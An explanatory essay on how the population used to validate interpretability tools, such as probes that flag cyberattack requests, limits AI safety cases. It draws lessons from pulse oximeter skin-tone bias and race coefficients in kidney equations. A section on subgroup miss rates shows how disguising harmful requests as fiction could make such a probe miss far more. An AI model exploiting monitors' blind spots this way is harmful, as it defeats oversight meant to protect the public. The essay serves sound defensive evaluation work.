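# Validation populations for interpretability evidence in AI safety cases: lessons from clinical instruments tested on narrow groups

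## What a safety case is and why the validation population matters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British defence rules, for example, ask for a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries where failures can kill people, such as carmaking and healthcare, have followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies for managing the risks of their models.

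Some evidence in AI safety cases comes from interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity to find out what the model represents or why it acts as it does. Researchers test these tools on a set of prompts, behaviours and models that may differ considerably from the cases in which developers later rely on them. Medicine has had the same problem with its instruments. For example, manufacturers tested pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen with a fingertip sensor, on healthy volunteers, few of whom had dark skin.

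### Claim, argument, evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat assistant and claims that it will rarely give the public useful help with a cyberattack. The evidence is a test in which a monitoring tool caught 95 of 100 requests for such help. The argument is that the service refuses every request the tool flags, and that the 100 test requests resemble the ones real attackers will send. Without that resemblance, we can't infer from the test how many real attackers' requests the tool will catch.

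The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add a fourth component, the scope, which sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. Their sketch for an imagined model records who can use it (anyone with a free online account), what monitoring is in place, and how much the model can improve before the developer must write a new case. Published cases can be vaguer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

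### What interpretability tools do

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading its input and producing words. Interpretability evidence consists of findings from tools that work on these activations, offered in support of a claim about the model. Such evidence is seldom used alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety plan for Google DeepMind in which interpretability strengthens other safeguards, such as monitoring.

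A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request or a lie. Developers train it on activations from prompts they have labelled, then choose the score above which it raises a flag. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes that detect cyberattack requests.

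A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few for each activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that its training does not reward patterns that a person can understand. After training, a researcher or another model labels each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

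Other tools put activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a short English text, the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a related method in which a language model answers free-form questions about another model's activations.

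All of these tools learn from examples, and their results depend on which examples are used. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good pattern for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

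### Measuring an instrument's accuracy

An instrument's validation population is the set of cases on which testers measured its accuracy, and its intended-use population is the set of cases in which people will rely on it. A case is a patient for a blood test, but it might be a single request or a whole conversation for a probe used to monitor a chat service.

To measure accuracy, testers need a reference standard, an independent measurement that they take as the truth. The miss rate is the share of true cases that the instrument fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Medical papers usually give the complements: sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. (The medical figures below are converted to misses and false alarms.)

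The two rates depend on who is tested, so they are not fixed properties of an instrument. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a study with too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice. This error, called spectrum bias, occurs when the cases used to estimate a test's accuracy are easier to classify than those met in use.

Most diseases come in degrees, and every measurement carries some error, so a test mainly misclassifies people close to the cut-off between sick and well. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test tried at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either plainly pregnant or a companion who is very likely not, while the wider community includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.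 In their simulations, the miss rate was 15% and the false alarm rate 5% when true values followed a single bell curve, with many people near the cut-off. The rates fell to 2% and 1% when the sick and the well formed two separate clusters, with 20% of people ill in both cases.

Differences of this size can change a treatment decision. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, the test missed 3% of infections and gave false alarms for 3% of uninfected patients. In the second, which tested the general population, those rates were 28% and 8%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection based on the first report and a 50% chance based on the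 second.

A small group of difficult cases can also change the accuracy estimate in a real study. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, re-examined a study of a blood test for acute heart failure in breathless emergency patients. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart and were breathless for some other reason. Excluding those 72 would have lowered the false alarm rate from 24% to about 18%.

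The same thing can happen to a probe. Kramár and colleagues note that requests from attackers look much like requests from the security staff who defend against them. A tester who drew the harmless cases from recipes and holiday plans would miss this overlap and record very few false alarms. The tests Kramár and colleagues ran include harmless prompts that are deliberately hard to tell from attacks.

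### Narrow, small or wrongly labelled

A narrow validation population leaves out kinds of cases that occur in use. Adding more cases of the kinds already sampled makes the estimate from a small population more precise, but it doesn't make a narrow population broader. For example, testing a probe on ten thousand harmful requests in English would give a precise estimate of its miss rate in English but leave its miss rate in Welsh unknown. A large test can even mislead, because its small margin of error applies only to the kinds of cases that the testers sampled.

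When a reference standard is biased, a new test is judged against some wrong answers, even if the testers chose the cases well. Kohn and colleagues give the example of whooping cough, which is traditionally diagnosed by growing the bacterium in a culture. In a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 had the disease, but culture identified only eight of them. A newer genetic test caught five of those eight, an apparent miss rate of 37.5%. It caught ten of all 27 patients, a true miss rate of 63%. The genetic test looked better than it was because the patients whom culture missed were also harder for it to detect. When the errors of the two methods are unrelated, the new test looks worse than it is.

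An AI developer could make the same mistake by having a language model label the test prompts. If that model misses the same disguised requests as the probe, the probe's errors will be recorded as correct results. Adding more languages or topics to the test would not reveal them.

It is hard to find any reference standard for tools that put activations into words. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot directly check whether an explanation is accurate, so it scores how closely an activation rebuilt from the explanation matches the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a close match proves only that the text carries enough information to identify the activation; the text may still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev that supports their objection. The explanations identified the right activation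 among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but were worse than simple probes at classifying the same activations.

Researchers can create a known answer by deliberately training a behaviour into a model and then testing whether a tool finds it. This is called a planted behaviour, and a model that carries one for research is called a model organism. This method provides a reference standard, but planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident.

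### How the mix of cases sets the miss rate

A subgroup is a part of a population, defined by a stated attribute, for which testers report accuracy separately. The miss rate for a whole population is the weighted average of the miss rates in its subgroups:

**overall miss rate = sum over subgroups of (share × miss rate)**

A subgroup's share is the fraction of true cases, here harmful requests, that belong to it, and the shares add up to one. The same formula gives the overall false alarm rate if the shares are fractions of the harmless cases instead.

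A hypothetical probe misses 5% of plainly worded harmful requests and 40% of those disguised as fiction. It receives 1,000 harmful requests in two different mixes of these types.

| | Miss rate | Requests, 90/10 mix | Missed | Requests, 50/50 mix | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 5% | 900 | 45 | 500 | 25 |
| Disguised as fiction | 40% | 100 | 40 | 500 | 200 |
| All | | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) | 1,000 | 225 (22.5%) |

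The probe has the same weights and threshold in both mixes. But a developer who validated it on the first and deployed it on the second would let through more than two and a half times as many harmful requests as the test suggested.

An overall miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are split between subgroups. In the 90/10 mix, 8.5% could come from a probe that misses 8.5% of each kind of request, or from one that misses no plain requests and 85% of the disguised ones. If the testers had included no disguised requests, that subgroup's miss rate would have dropped out of the sum and the published figure would have been 5%. Reporting a separate miss rate for each subgroup avoids this, because a reader can then calculate the overall rate for any other mix. Kramár and colleagues measure the miss rate separately for five kinds of attack, including long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written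 to get round a model's safeguards).

Patients do not choose their symptoms to defeat a blood test, but attackers who learn that fictional framing works will use more of it. As its share approaches 100%, the overall miss rate rises towards 40%. The true rate could be higher still, because the formula adjusts for a change in the mix of subgroups but assumes that the miss rate within each one stays the same. If real attackers write subtler fiction than the testers did, spectrum bias within that subgroup makes the 40% figure too low.

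Extrapolation means inferring that a finding made in one population holds in another. If testers have covered every subgroup and only the subgroups' shares differ, a weighted average of the subgroup results largely corrects for the difference. Extrapolating to a subgroup that nobody tested is harder, and AI developers can expect to face this problem often. People discover new uses for a model after its release, and a supplier may update the model underneath an application without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out. In a safety case, a developer could restrict the claim to the kinds of cases that the testers covered, or give some reason to think that the tool works the same way on the rest.

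## Pulse oximeters: tested on healthy volunteers, few with dark skin

Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, presented the idea behind the pulse oximeter in 1974. Hospitals use the device, usually a clip worn on a finger, to decide who needs extra oxygen, and many people used one at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. Manufacturers test it on healthy adults, but doctors rely on it most for seriously ill patients.

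A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin (the blood's oxygen-carrying protein) that has oxygen attached. The reference standard is a measurement of blood from an artery, made with a machine called a co-oximeter. Doctors write SaO2 for the saturation measured in the blood sample and SpO2 for the oximeter's estimate.

### How the device turns light into a percentage

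*Ninety years of pulse oximetry* (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024) describes how a pulse oximeter works. The clip shines light of two wavelengths through the finger, usually about 660 nanometres (red) and 940 nanometres (infrared), and a detector measures how much comes out. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light and less of the infrared than haemoglobin with oxygen.

Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, so the device has to separate the arteries from everything else. It does this by using the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the arteries of the finger, and the light that gets through ripples in time with it. At each wavelength the device divides the size of the ripple by the steady level of light. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

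**R = (red ripple ÷ steady red light) / (infrared ripple ÷ steady infrared light)**

A high R means that the arterial blood is absorbing a lot of red light and is therefore short of oxygen.

Each device needs a calibration curve to convert R into a saturation, and the manufacturer has to find that curve by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff record R and draw arterial blood to measure its oxygen saturation (SaO2). (Researchers who plant a behaviour in an AI model also create the condition they want to detect.) The manufacturer then fits a curve to the pairs of R and SaO2. Volunteers' saturation can be lowered safely only to a certain point. Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023) note in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment of Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation* that manufacturers usually extrapolate the curve below that point.

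Engineers had good reason to think that skin colour would not matter. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the same fraction of the light throughout the heartbeat, so it should shrink the ripple and the steady level by the same proportion and leave R unchanged.

This reasoning holds for light of a single wavelength, but commercial oximeters emit a band of wavelengths. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute the error to this in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*. Melanin absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly, so it alters the mix of light that reaches the blood, and a curve fitted to lighter skin no longer applies. An experiment on live pigs, reported in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025), is consistent with this. Pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in saturation, so the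 oximeter's output changed too little, an error that makes an oximeter read too high when a patient's oxygen falls.

### Who the volunteers were

Few of the early volunteers had dark skin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2013, which it proposed to tighten in 2025, asking for at least two dark-skinned participants or 15% of the total. In a trial of ten people, that means two. Each volunteer gives dozens of blood samples, so a trial can collect well over a hundred readings from dark-skinned participants while testing only two people.

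The volunteers were also much healthier than patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) describes a typical group, aged 18 to 50 and screened for illness. By contrast, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) covers patients on general wards in Veterans Health Administration hospitals, which treat former members of the US armed forces. The median age was 69 for white patients and 66 for Black patients, and about 35% of both groups had heart failure.

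Illness matters because a pulse oximeter depends on the pulse in the finger, which low blood pressure and diseased arteries weaken. As *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* (2025) acknowledges, tests on healthy volunteers provide no information about accuracy in such conditions. None of the eight volunteer studies that Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024) found for their review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation of arterial oxygen saturation*, included children.

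### How a pooled accuracy figure hides a subgroup

Manufacturers summarise an oximeter's accuracy in one number, A_rms, the root mean square of the differences between SpO2 and SaO2. For n pairs of readings:

**A_rms = √[ sum of (SpO2 − SaO2)² / n ] = √(bias² + SD²)**

Bias is the average difference, and it is positive when the oximeter reads too high. SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely the differences scatter around that average. According to Valbuena and colleagues, the FDA requires an A_rms of no more than 2% to 3% before it approves a device.

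Consider an invented trial in which 15% of the readings come from people with dark skin, and the oximeter works less well on them.

| | Share of readings | Bias | SD | A_rms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 85% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Darker skin | 15% | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| All | 100% | 0.45 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The pooled figure is the square root of 0.85 × 1.5² + 0.15 × (3² + 2²), which is about 2.0, so the device passes a 3% limit. It would fail on the darker-skinned group alone, but it would still pass if that group supplied 62% of the readings. Recruiting more people with dark skin therefore isn't enough if the manufacturer still reports a single number.

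The difference between an A_rms of 1.5 and one of 3.6 can affect a patient's care. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87% and a nurse will act only on a reading below 92%. The nurse will miss the problem if the oximeter reads at least five points too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens about once in 2,300 readings for the lighter-skinned group and once in six for the darker-skinned group. A_rms also treats a reading three points too high the same as one three points too low, though only the first can conceal a lack of oxygen.

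### What researchers found in hospitals

Small studies had pointed to a problem with dark skin for decades, but it was a University of Michigan study published in December 2020 that drew wide attention. The researchers searched hospital records for oximeter readings taken within ten minutes of an arterial blood sample. They counted cases of occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96% while the true saturation was below 88%.

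The data from the university's hospital included 10,789 pairs of readings from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients, all receiving extra oxygen. Among the reassuring oximeter readings, the patient's actual saturation was below 88% for 11.7% of those from Black patients, compared with 3.6% of those from White patients. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation barely changed the result. In records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients.

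Those patients were very ill, so Valbuena and colleagues studied patients on general wards. They used 30,039 pairs of readings taken in veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019, and counted any reading of 92% or more as reassuring. Patients had occult hypoxaemia in 19.6% of reassuring readings for Black patients, 16.2% for Hispanic patients and 15.6% for white patients. The difference between Hispanic and white patients was statistically significant only after adjustment for age, illness and other factors.

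A single blood sample can't reliably correct an oximeter's error for a particular patient, because the error varies within a person as well as between people. Valbuena and colleagues studied patients who had two pairs of oximeter and blood readings on the same day. When the first pair showed no occult hypoxaemia, the second showed it in 2.5% of white patients and 6.5% of Black patients. The error varied more in Black patients.

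In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues (2022) compared 9,023 pairs of oximeter and arterial blood readings from 1,061 patients at one hospital in Michigan. Among reassuring oximeter readings, 9.6% of those from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children missed low blood oxygen (occult hypoxaemia). Nearly all of the difference was in readings of 92% to 96%, where the shares were 29.3% for Black children and 13.4% for White children. Above 96%, they were 2.6% and 2.5%. Doctors rarely take arterial blood from children outside intensive care, so these patients were probably all critically ill.

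These percentages show how many reassuring readings were wrong, whereas a miss rate would show how many patients with low oxygen got a reassuring reading. They also depend on how common low oxygen is, so a ward with sicker patients will have more occult hypoxaemia even if its oximeters are equally good. Martin and colleagues warn against comparing such figures between studies for this reason. Even within a study, comparing Black and White patients this way assumes that low oxygen is equally common in both groups. Only three of the 18 studies of hospital records in Martin and colleagues' review gave the miss rate.

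### Delayed treatment and uncounted breathing problems

During the pandemic, hospitals used saturation thresholds to judge how severe a case of Covid-19 was, so a reading a few points too high could make a patient look too well for treatment. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) describes earlier work by the same group at five hospitals, in which overestimates delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment. That work used a statistical model to predict the patients' arterial saturation. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* (2026), in a summary of the Covid-19 evidence, reports that among patients whom doctors eventually recognised as eligible, the median delay was an hour longer for Black patients than for White patients.

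Aoki and colleagues cite a study by Henry and others in which occult hypoxaemia was associated with about three times the odds of dying in hospital for surgical patients and 1.3 times the odds for those in intensive care. Records like these can't show how many of the deaths a better oximeter would have prevented, because the sickest patients may be more likely both to have misleading readings and to die.

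Sleep clinics use oximeters to help grade sleep apnoea, a condition in which a person's breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during the night, by counting these events. Under a common rule, a partial loss of airflow counts only if saturation also falls by at least 4%. An oximeter that responds too weakly to changes in oxygen, as in the pig experiment, would record smaller falls, so the clinic would miss some events.

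Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham looked for this in two long-running health studies. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) summarizes their paper in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*. The proportion of airflow events that met the 4% rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one study, and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers graded severity by how heart rate responded to each event, they found no comparable difference. The heart-rate measure also predicted heart disease or death in Black participants, while the oxygen-based measures did not do so reliably. Without arterial blood samples, however, we can't rule out that Black participants' oxygen really did fall less.

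Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, reached a more reassuring result. They compared the 4% rule, the only one US Medicare accepts, with a looser rule that requires a fall of 3% or a brief awakening. The choice of rule affected diagnosis differently for men and women but not for different races. This doesn't rule out racial bias in diagnosis, because both rules use the oximeter. If the oximeter understates every fall in Black patients, either rule could miss events.

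### Why a laboratory found almost no difference

Barker and Wilson tested an oximeter made by Masimo on 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. Staff lowered each volunteer's saturation in six steps from 100% to 70% and took 7,183 blood samples in all, each paired with a simultaneous oximeter reading. The device read slightly low in both groups, and its A_rms was 1.42% for Black and 1.35% for White volunteers. Occult hypoxaemia occurred in two pairs of readings, both from White volunteers.

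Barker and Wilson work for Masimo, as its chief science officer and chief medical officer, and the data came from the company's own laboratory. Their explanation is still plausible. Masimo calibrates and validates its oximeters on nearly equal numbers of people with dark and light skin, and Barker and Wilson say its software reduces the influence of pigment. They also point out that most of the hospital studies did not record which make of oximeter the staff used.

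The table sets their results beside two of the hospital studies. The hospital A_rms figures follow from the published biases and standard deviations.

| | Group | Bias | SD | A_rms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barker and Wilson | White volunteers | −0.05 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| | Black volunteers | −0.20 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| Andrist and colleagues | White children | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| | Black children | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
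| Valbuena and colleagues | White ward patients | 2.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| | Black ward patients | 4.0 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

Pulse oximeter error differs far more between healthy volunteers and hospital patients than between races. Even for white patients, the error on the wards was more than twice the FDA's upper limit. On these figures, testing only healthy people hid more error than testing few people with dark skin, although part of the hospital error comes from how researchers collected the data.

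Barker and Wilson object to the timing. Under the international standard for oximeters, readings more than 30 seconds apart do not count as simultaneous. The hospital studies paired readings taken up to ten minutes apart, and a patient's oxygen level can change in that time. The delay must have added scatter, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between races. When Valbuena and colleagues repeated their analysis with shorter windows, the adjusted gap in occult hypoxaemia between Black and white patients was 3.7 percentage points with readings up to five minutes apart and 4.6 with readings up to two minutes apart, compared with 4.0 at up to ten minutes.

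Selection is another difficulty, because doctors are more likely to take arterial blood when they distrust an oximeter reading. Hospital records therefore probably exaggerate how often the readings are wrong. But this could produce the racial gap only if doctors were better at spotting misleading readings in Black patients than in white patients, and Valbuena and colleagues know of no evidence that they are. Barker and Wilson also complain that many studies ignored abnormal forms of haemoglobin that can distort a reading, such as the one carbon monoxide produces. In one analysis, the Michigan researchers had excluded patients with high levels of the carbon monoxide form, and their result held.

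The difference between devices is harder to dismiss. In a study of infants that Aoki and colleagues review, a Masimo oximeter read 0.8 points too high on average and a Nellcor oximeter read 3.9 points too high. But good results in volunteers may not hold in patients. Martin and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used Masimo and Philips oximeters on 394 intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand. Relative to the true saturation, readings were 2.4 points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. Barker and Wilson themselves call for trials in critically ill patients.

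The bias also depends on the oxygen level. Martin and colleagues report laboratory tests in which three older devices read only 0.17 points too high for dark-skinned volunteers when true saturation was between 90% and 100%. The bias rose to 0.93 points between 80% and 90%, 2.01 between 70% and 80%, and 3.56 between 60% and 70%. A study that includes few people with low oxygen will therefore tend to find little bias.

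In some patients, low oxygen may affect oximeter error more than race does. *The Agreement Between Pulse Oximetry and Measured Arterial Oxygen Saturations* (2026) examined patients born with only one working pumping chamber in the heart, after recent surgery. A Nellcor oximeter read too high by an average of 5.0 points in White patients and 5.2 in Black patients, and the error depended mainly on the saturation. With only 38 Black patients and very scattered readings, the study could easily have missed a difference of a point or two between the groups.

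### What the reviews conclude

Martin and colleagues gathered 44 studies with at least 222,644 participants. In 30 of them, oximeters were more likely to overestimate oxygen saturation in people with darker skin, or in ethnic groups the researchers assumed to have darker skin. The results varied with study design. Of the 18 studies of hospital records, 17 found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity, but half of the 18 studies that recruited patients in advance found none related to skin tone.

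Several of those negative studies could hardly have found a problem. The largest recruited 400 hospital patients, only one of whom had dark skin. Another tested 100 critically ill patients with dark skin, but had no light-skinned patients for comparison, and most of the saturations it recorded were above 95%. A third, with 295 emergency patients, found the same average error across skin tones, but the oximeter's signal was unstable in 32% of patients with dark skin and 11% of the others, which an average of the successful readings would not reveal.

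Martin and colleagues judged the overall evidence to be of moderate certainty and considered the studies too different to combine. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, combined a narrower set of 15 studies and estimated that occult hypoxaemia was 67% more common among Black than White patients (95% confidence interval 47% to 90%). They were less sure about the effects on treatment, and they found no studies of people outside hospital, although people also rely on the device at home.

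### Race as a stand-in for skin tone

Melanin affects the light that a pulse oximeter measures, but most of these studies sorted patients by race, because hospitals record race and seldom skin tone. In the review by Martin and colleagues, researchers had measured the skin tone of only 1.1% of participants.

Race is a rough guide to skin pigment. Barker and Wilson graded their volunteers on a numbered scale of skin colour. Those who identified as Black ranged from 4 to 9 and those who identified as White from 1 to 4, so the groups overlapped at 4. Because of such overlap, comparing racial groups tends to understate the error due to dark skin. Suppose an oximeter reads three points too high on dark skin and correctly on light skin, and 80% of the Black patients and 10% of the White patients in a study have dark skin. The average error will be 2.4 points for Black patients and 0.3 points for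 White patients, a gap of 2.1 points instead of 3.

Race is also associated with illnesses and treatments that may affect the readings for reasons unrelated to pigment. In the children's study, for example, Black patients needed more help with breathing than White patients. A comparison by race can show that a group gets worse readings, but not whether melanin is the cause or which members of the group are most at risk.

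Skin tone is also hard to measure. Many researchers match skin to a colour chart by eye, so the result depends on the lighting and the observer. Martin and colleagues cite work finding that the Fitzpatrick scale, a common six-level classification, gives invalid results for 40% to 60% of people. A spectrophotometer, which measures the light that skin reflects, is more objective, but only one of their 44 studies used one.

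Martin then led a larger study that did. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) reports on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and 11,018 pairs of readings. The researchers tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to Covid-19 patients for use at home. The Intensive Care Society, in *NIHR pulse oximetry study* (2026), describes the differences in average readings between skin tones as small. But according to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, when patients' true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed readings above 94% more often in those with darker skin, by up to 35 percentage points. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

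We would expect this pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms from an instrument that reads slightly too high. A displayed threshold of 94% corresponds to a lower true saturation in a patient with dark skin than in one with light skin. Because many patients have saturations close to the threshold, a small shift changes many results. The study gives strong evidence about these devices in intensive care, but the health service had supplied them to people well enough to stay at home.

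## Reference groups, cut-offs and corrections by race

A pulse oximeter that reads too high gives the doctor a wrong measurement. Other instruments measure accurately, and the error comes when someone converts the measurement into a judgment such as "normal" or "impaired". For example, a laboratory can accurately measure a substance in a patient's blood, but the doctor can still misjudge how well the patient's kidneys work because researchers developed the conversion formula on people unlike the patient.

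A reference group is the set of people whose results define what to expect. A cut-off is the value at which a result's classification changes, and it often comes directly from the reference group. For example, lung clinics commonly treat a result as abnormal if it is below the 5th percentile for healthy non-smokers, so by design one in twenty healthy non-smokers gets an abnormal result. According to *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory*, the reference group should ideally represent the community that the laboratory serves.

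Calibration is the agreement between an instrument's output and the true value. A kidney equation is well calibrated for a group if the members who get an estimate of 60 have a true value of 60 on average. An equation can be well calibrated for a whole population even if it overestimates in one subgroup and underestimates in another, because the errors cancel.

Measurement invariance means that the same score means the same thing in every group. More exactly, people with the same true level of whatever the test measures have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

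**P(score | true level, group) = P(score | true level)**

Different average scores don't show that a test lacks this property, because the groups may really differ. Researchers have to compare people whose true level is the same, and for that they need a reference standard. Kidney researchers have a good one. Researchers who study lung disease or cognition have weaker ones, which makes their disputes harder to settle. (The question has also reached the courts: *Ewert v. Canada* concerned psychological risk tests used on an Indigenous prisoner.)

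### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. To measure it, staff give the patient a tracer and time how fast the kidneys clear it. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes this as laborious, costly and invasive. Laboratories therefore usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. A high creatinine level suggests poor filtration, but muscle mass, diet and some drugs also affect the level.

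The MDRD equation, published in *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), is named after the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease trial. All 1,628 patients had chronic kidney disease. The researchers fitted the equation to a random 1,070 of them and tested it on the other 558, so the validation population came from the same trial. About 12% of the patients were Black, and few had diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease in the United States. Mohottige and colleagues add that study staff assigned each patient's ethnicity, probably by looking at skin colour. The analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as White.

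Black patients in the trial had higher creatinine on average than White patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR, so creatinine was not measurement-invariant in this sample. To compensate, the equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.18, or by 1.21 in a later, simpler version. The researchers cited earlier reports that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that those reports relied on convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle.

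The trial included no healthy people, which caused a separate error. Researchers later tested the equation on 3,896 people from 16 other studies. Its estimates were too low by a median of 3.4 millilitres per minute among people with an estimate below 60, and by 10.6 among those with an estimate of 60 or above.

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a replacement equation in 2009, based on data from 8,254 people with and without kidney disease. It reduced the error among people with higher estimates from 10.6 to 3.5 and kept a race coefficient, now 1.159. Nearly a third of the 8,254 people were Black, but many of them came from a single trial of Black Americans with high blood pressure. None of that trial's participants had diabetes, and almost half had an income below $15,000 a year.

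For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is as follows. (NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney research institute, lists the equivalent in other units.)

**estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black**

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the ratio 3.6 ÷ 0.9 is 4, and 4 to the power −1.209 is 0.187. The age term is 0.704, so the product 141 × 0.187 × 0.704 is about 18.6. Multiplying by 1.159 raises it to 21.5. The table also gives his result under a 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which the same group fitted without using race.

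| Equation | If the clinic records him as Black | If it records him as non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race coefficient | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| 2009, coefficient dropped | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 19.7 | 19.7 |

In the United States, a patient not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, this man qualifies only if the clinic records him as non-Black. A Black patient's creatinine had to be about 13% higher to produce the same estimate, since 1.159 to the power 1/1.209 is 1.13. Mohottige and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,658 Black patients who would have reached the threshold 1.9 years sooner without the coefficient.

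### What removing the coefficient did to accuracy

The CKD-EPI group tested several equations against measured GFR in 4,050 people from 12 studies. Some of the equations used cystatin C, a blood protein that is less sensitive than creatinine to muscle and diet. The table gives the median error for each of five equations in millilitres per minute, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

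| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009 creatinine, coefficient dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C alone, without race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 |

Some hospitals had dropped the coefficient, which nearly doubled the size of the error for Black patients and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation divided the error between the groups but left the gap between them just as wide. Varying the weight given to Black participants in the fitting, from none to all, changed each group's share of the error but not the gap. More diverse recruitment could not have closed the gap, because creatinine alone doesn't provide enough information.

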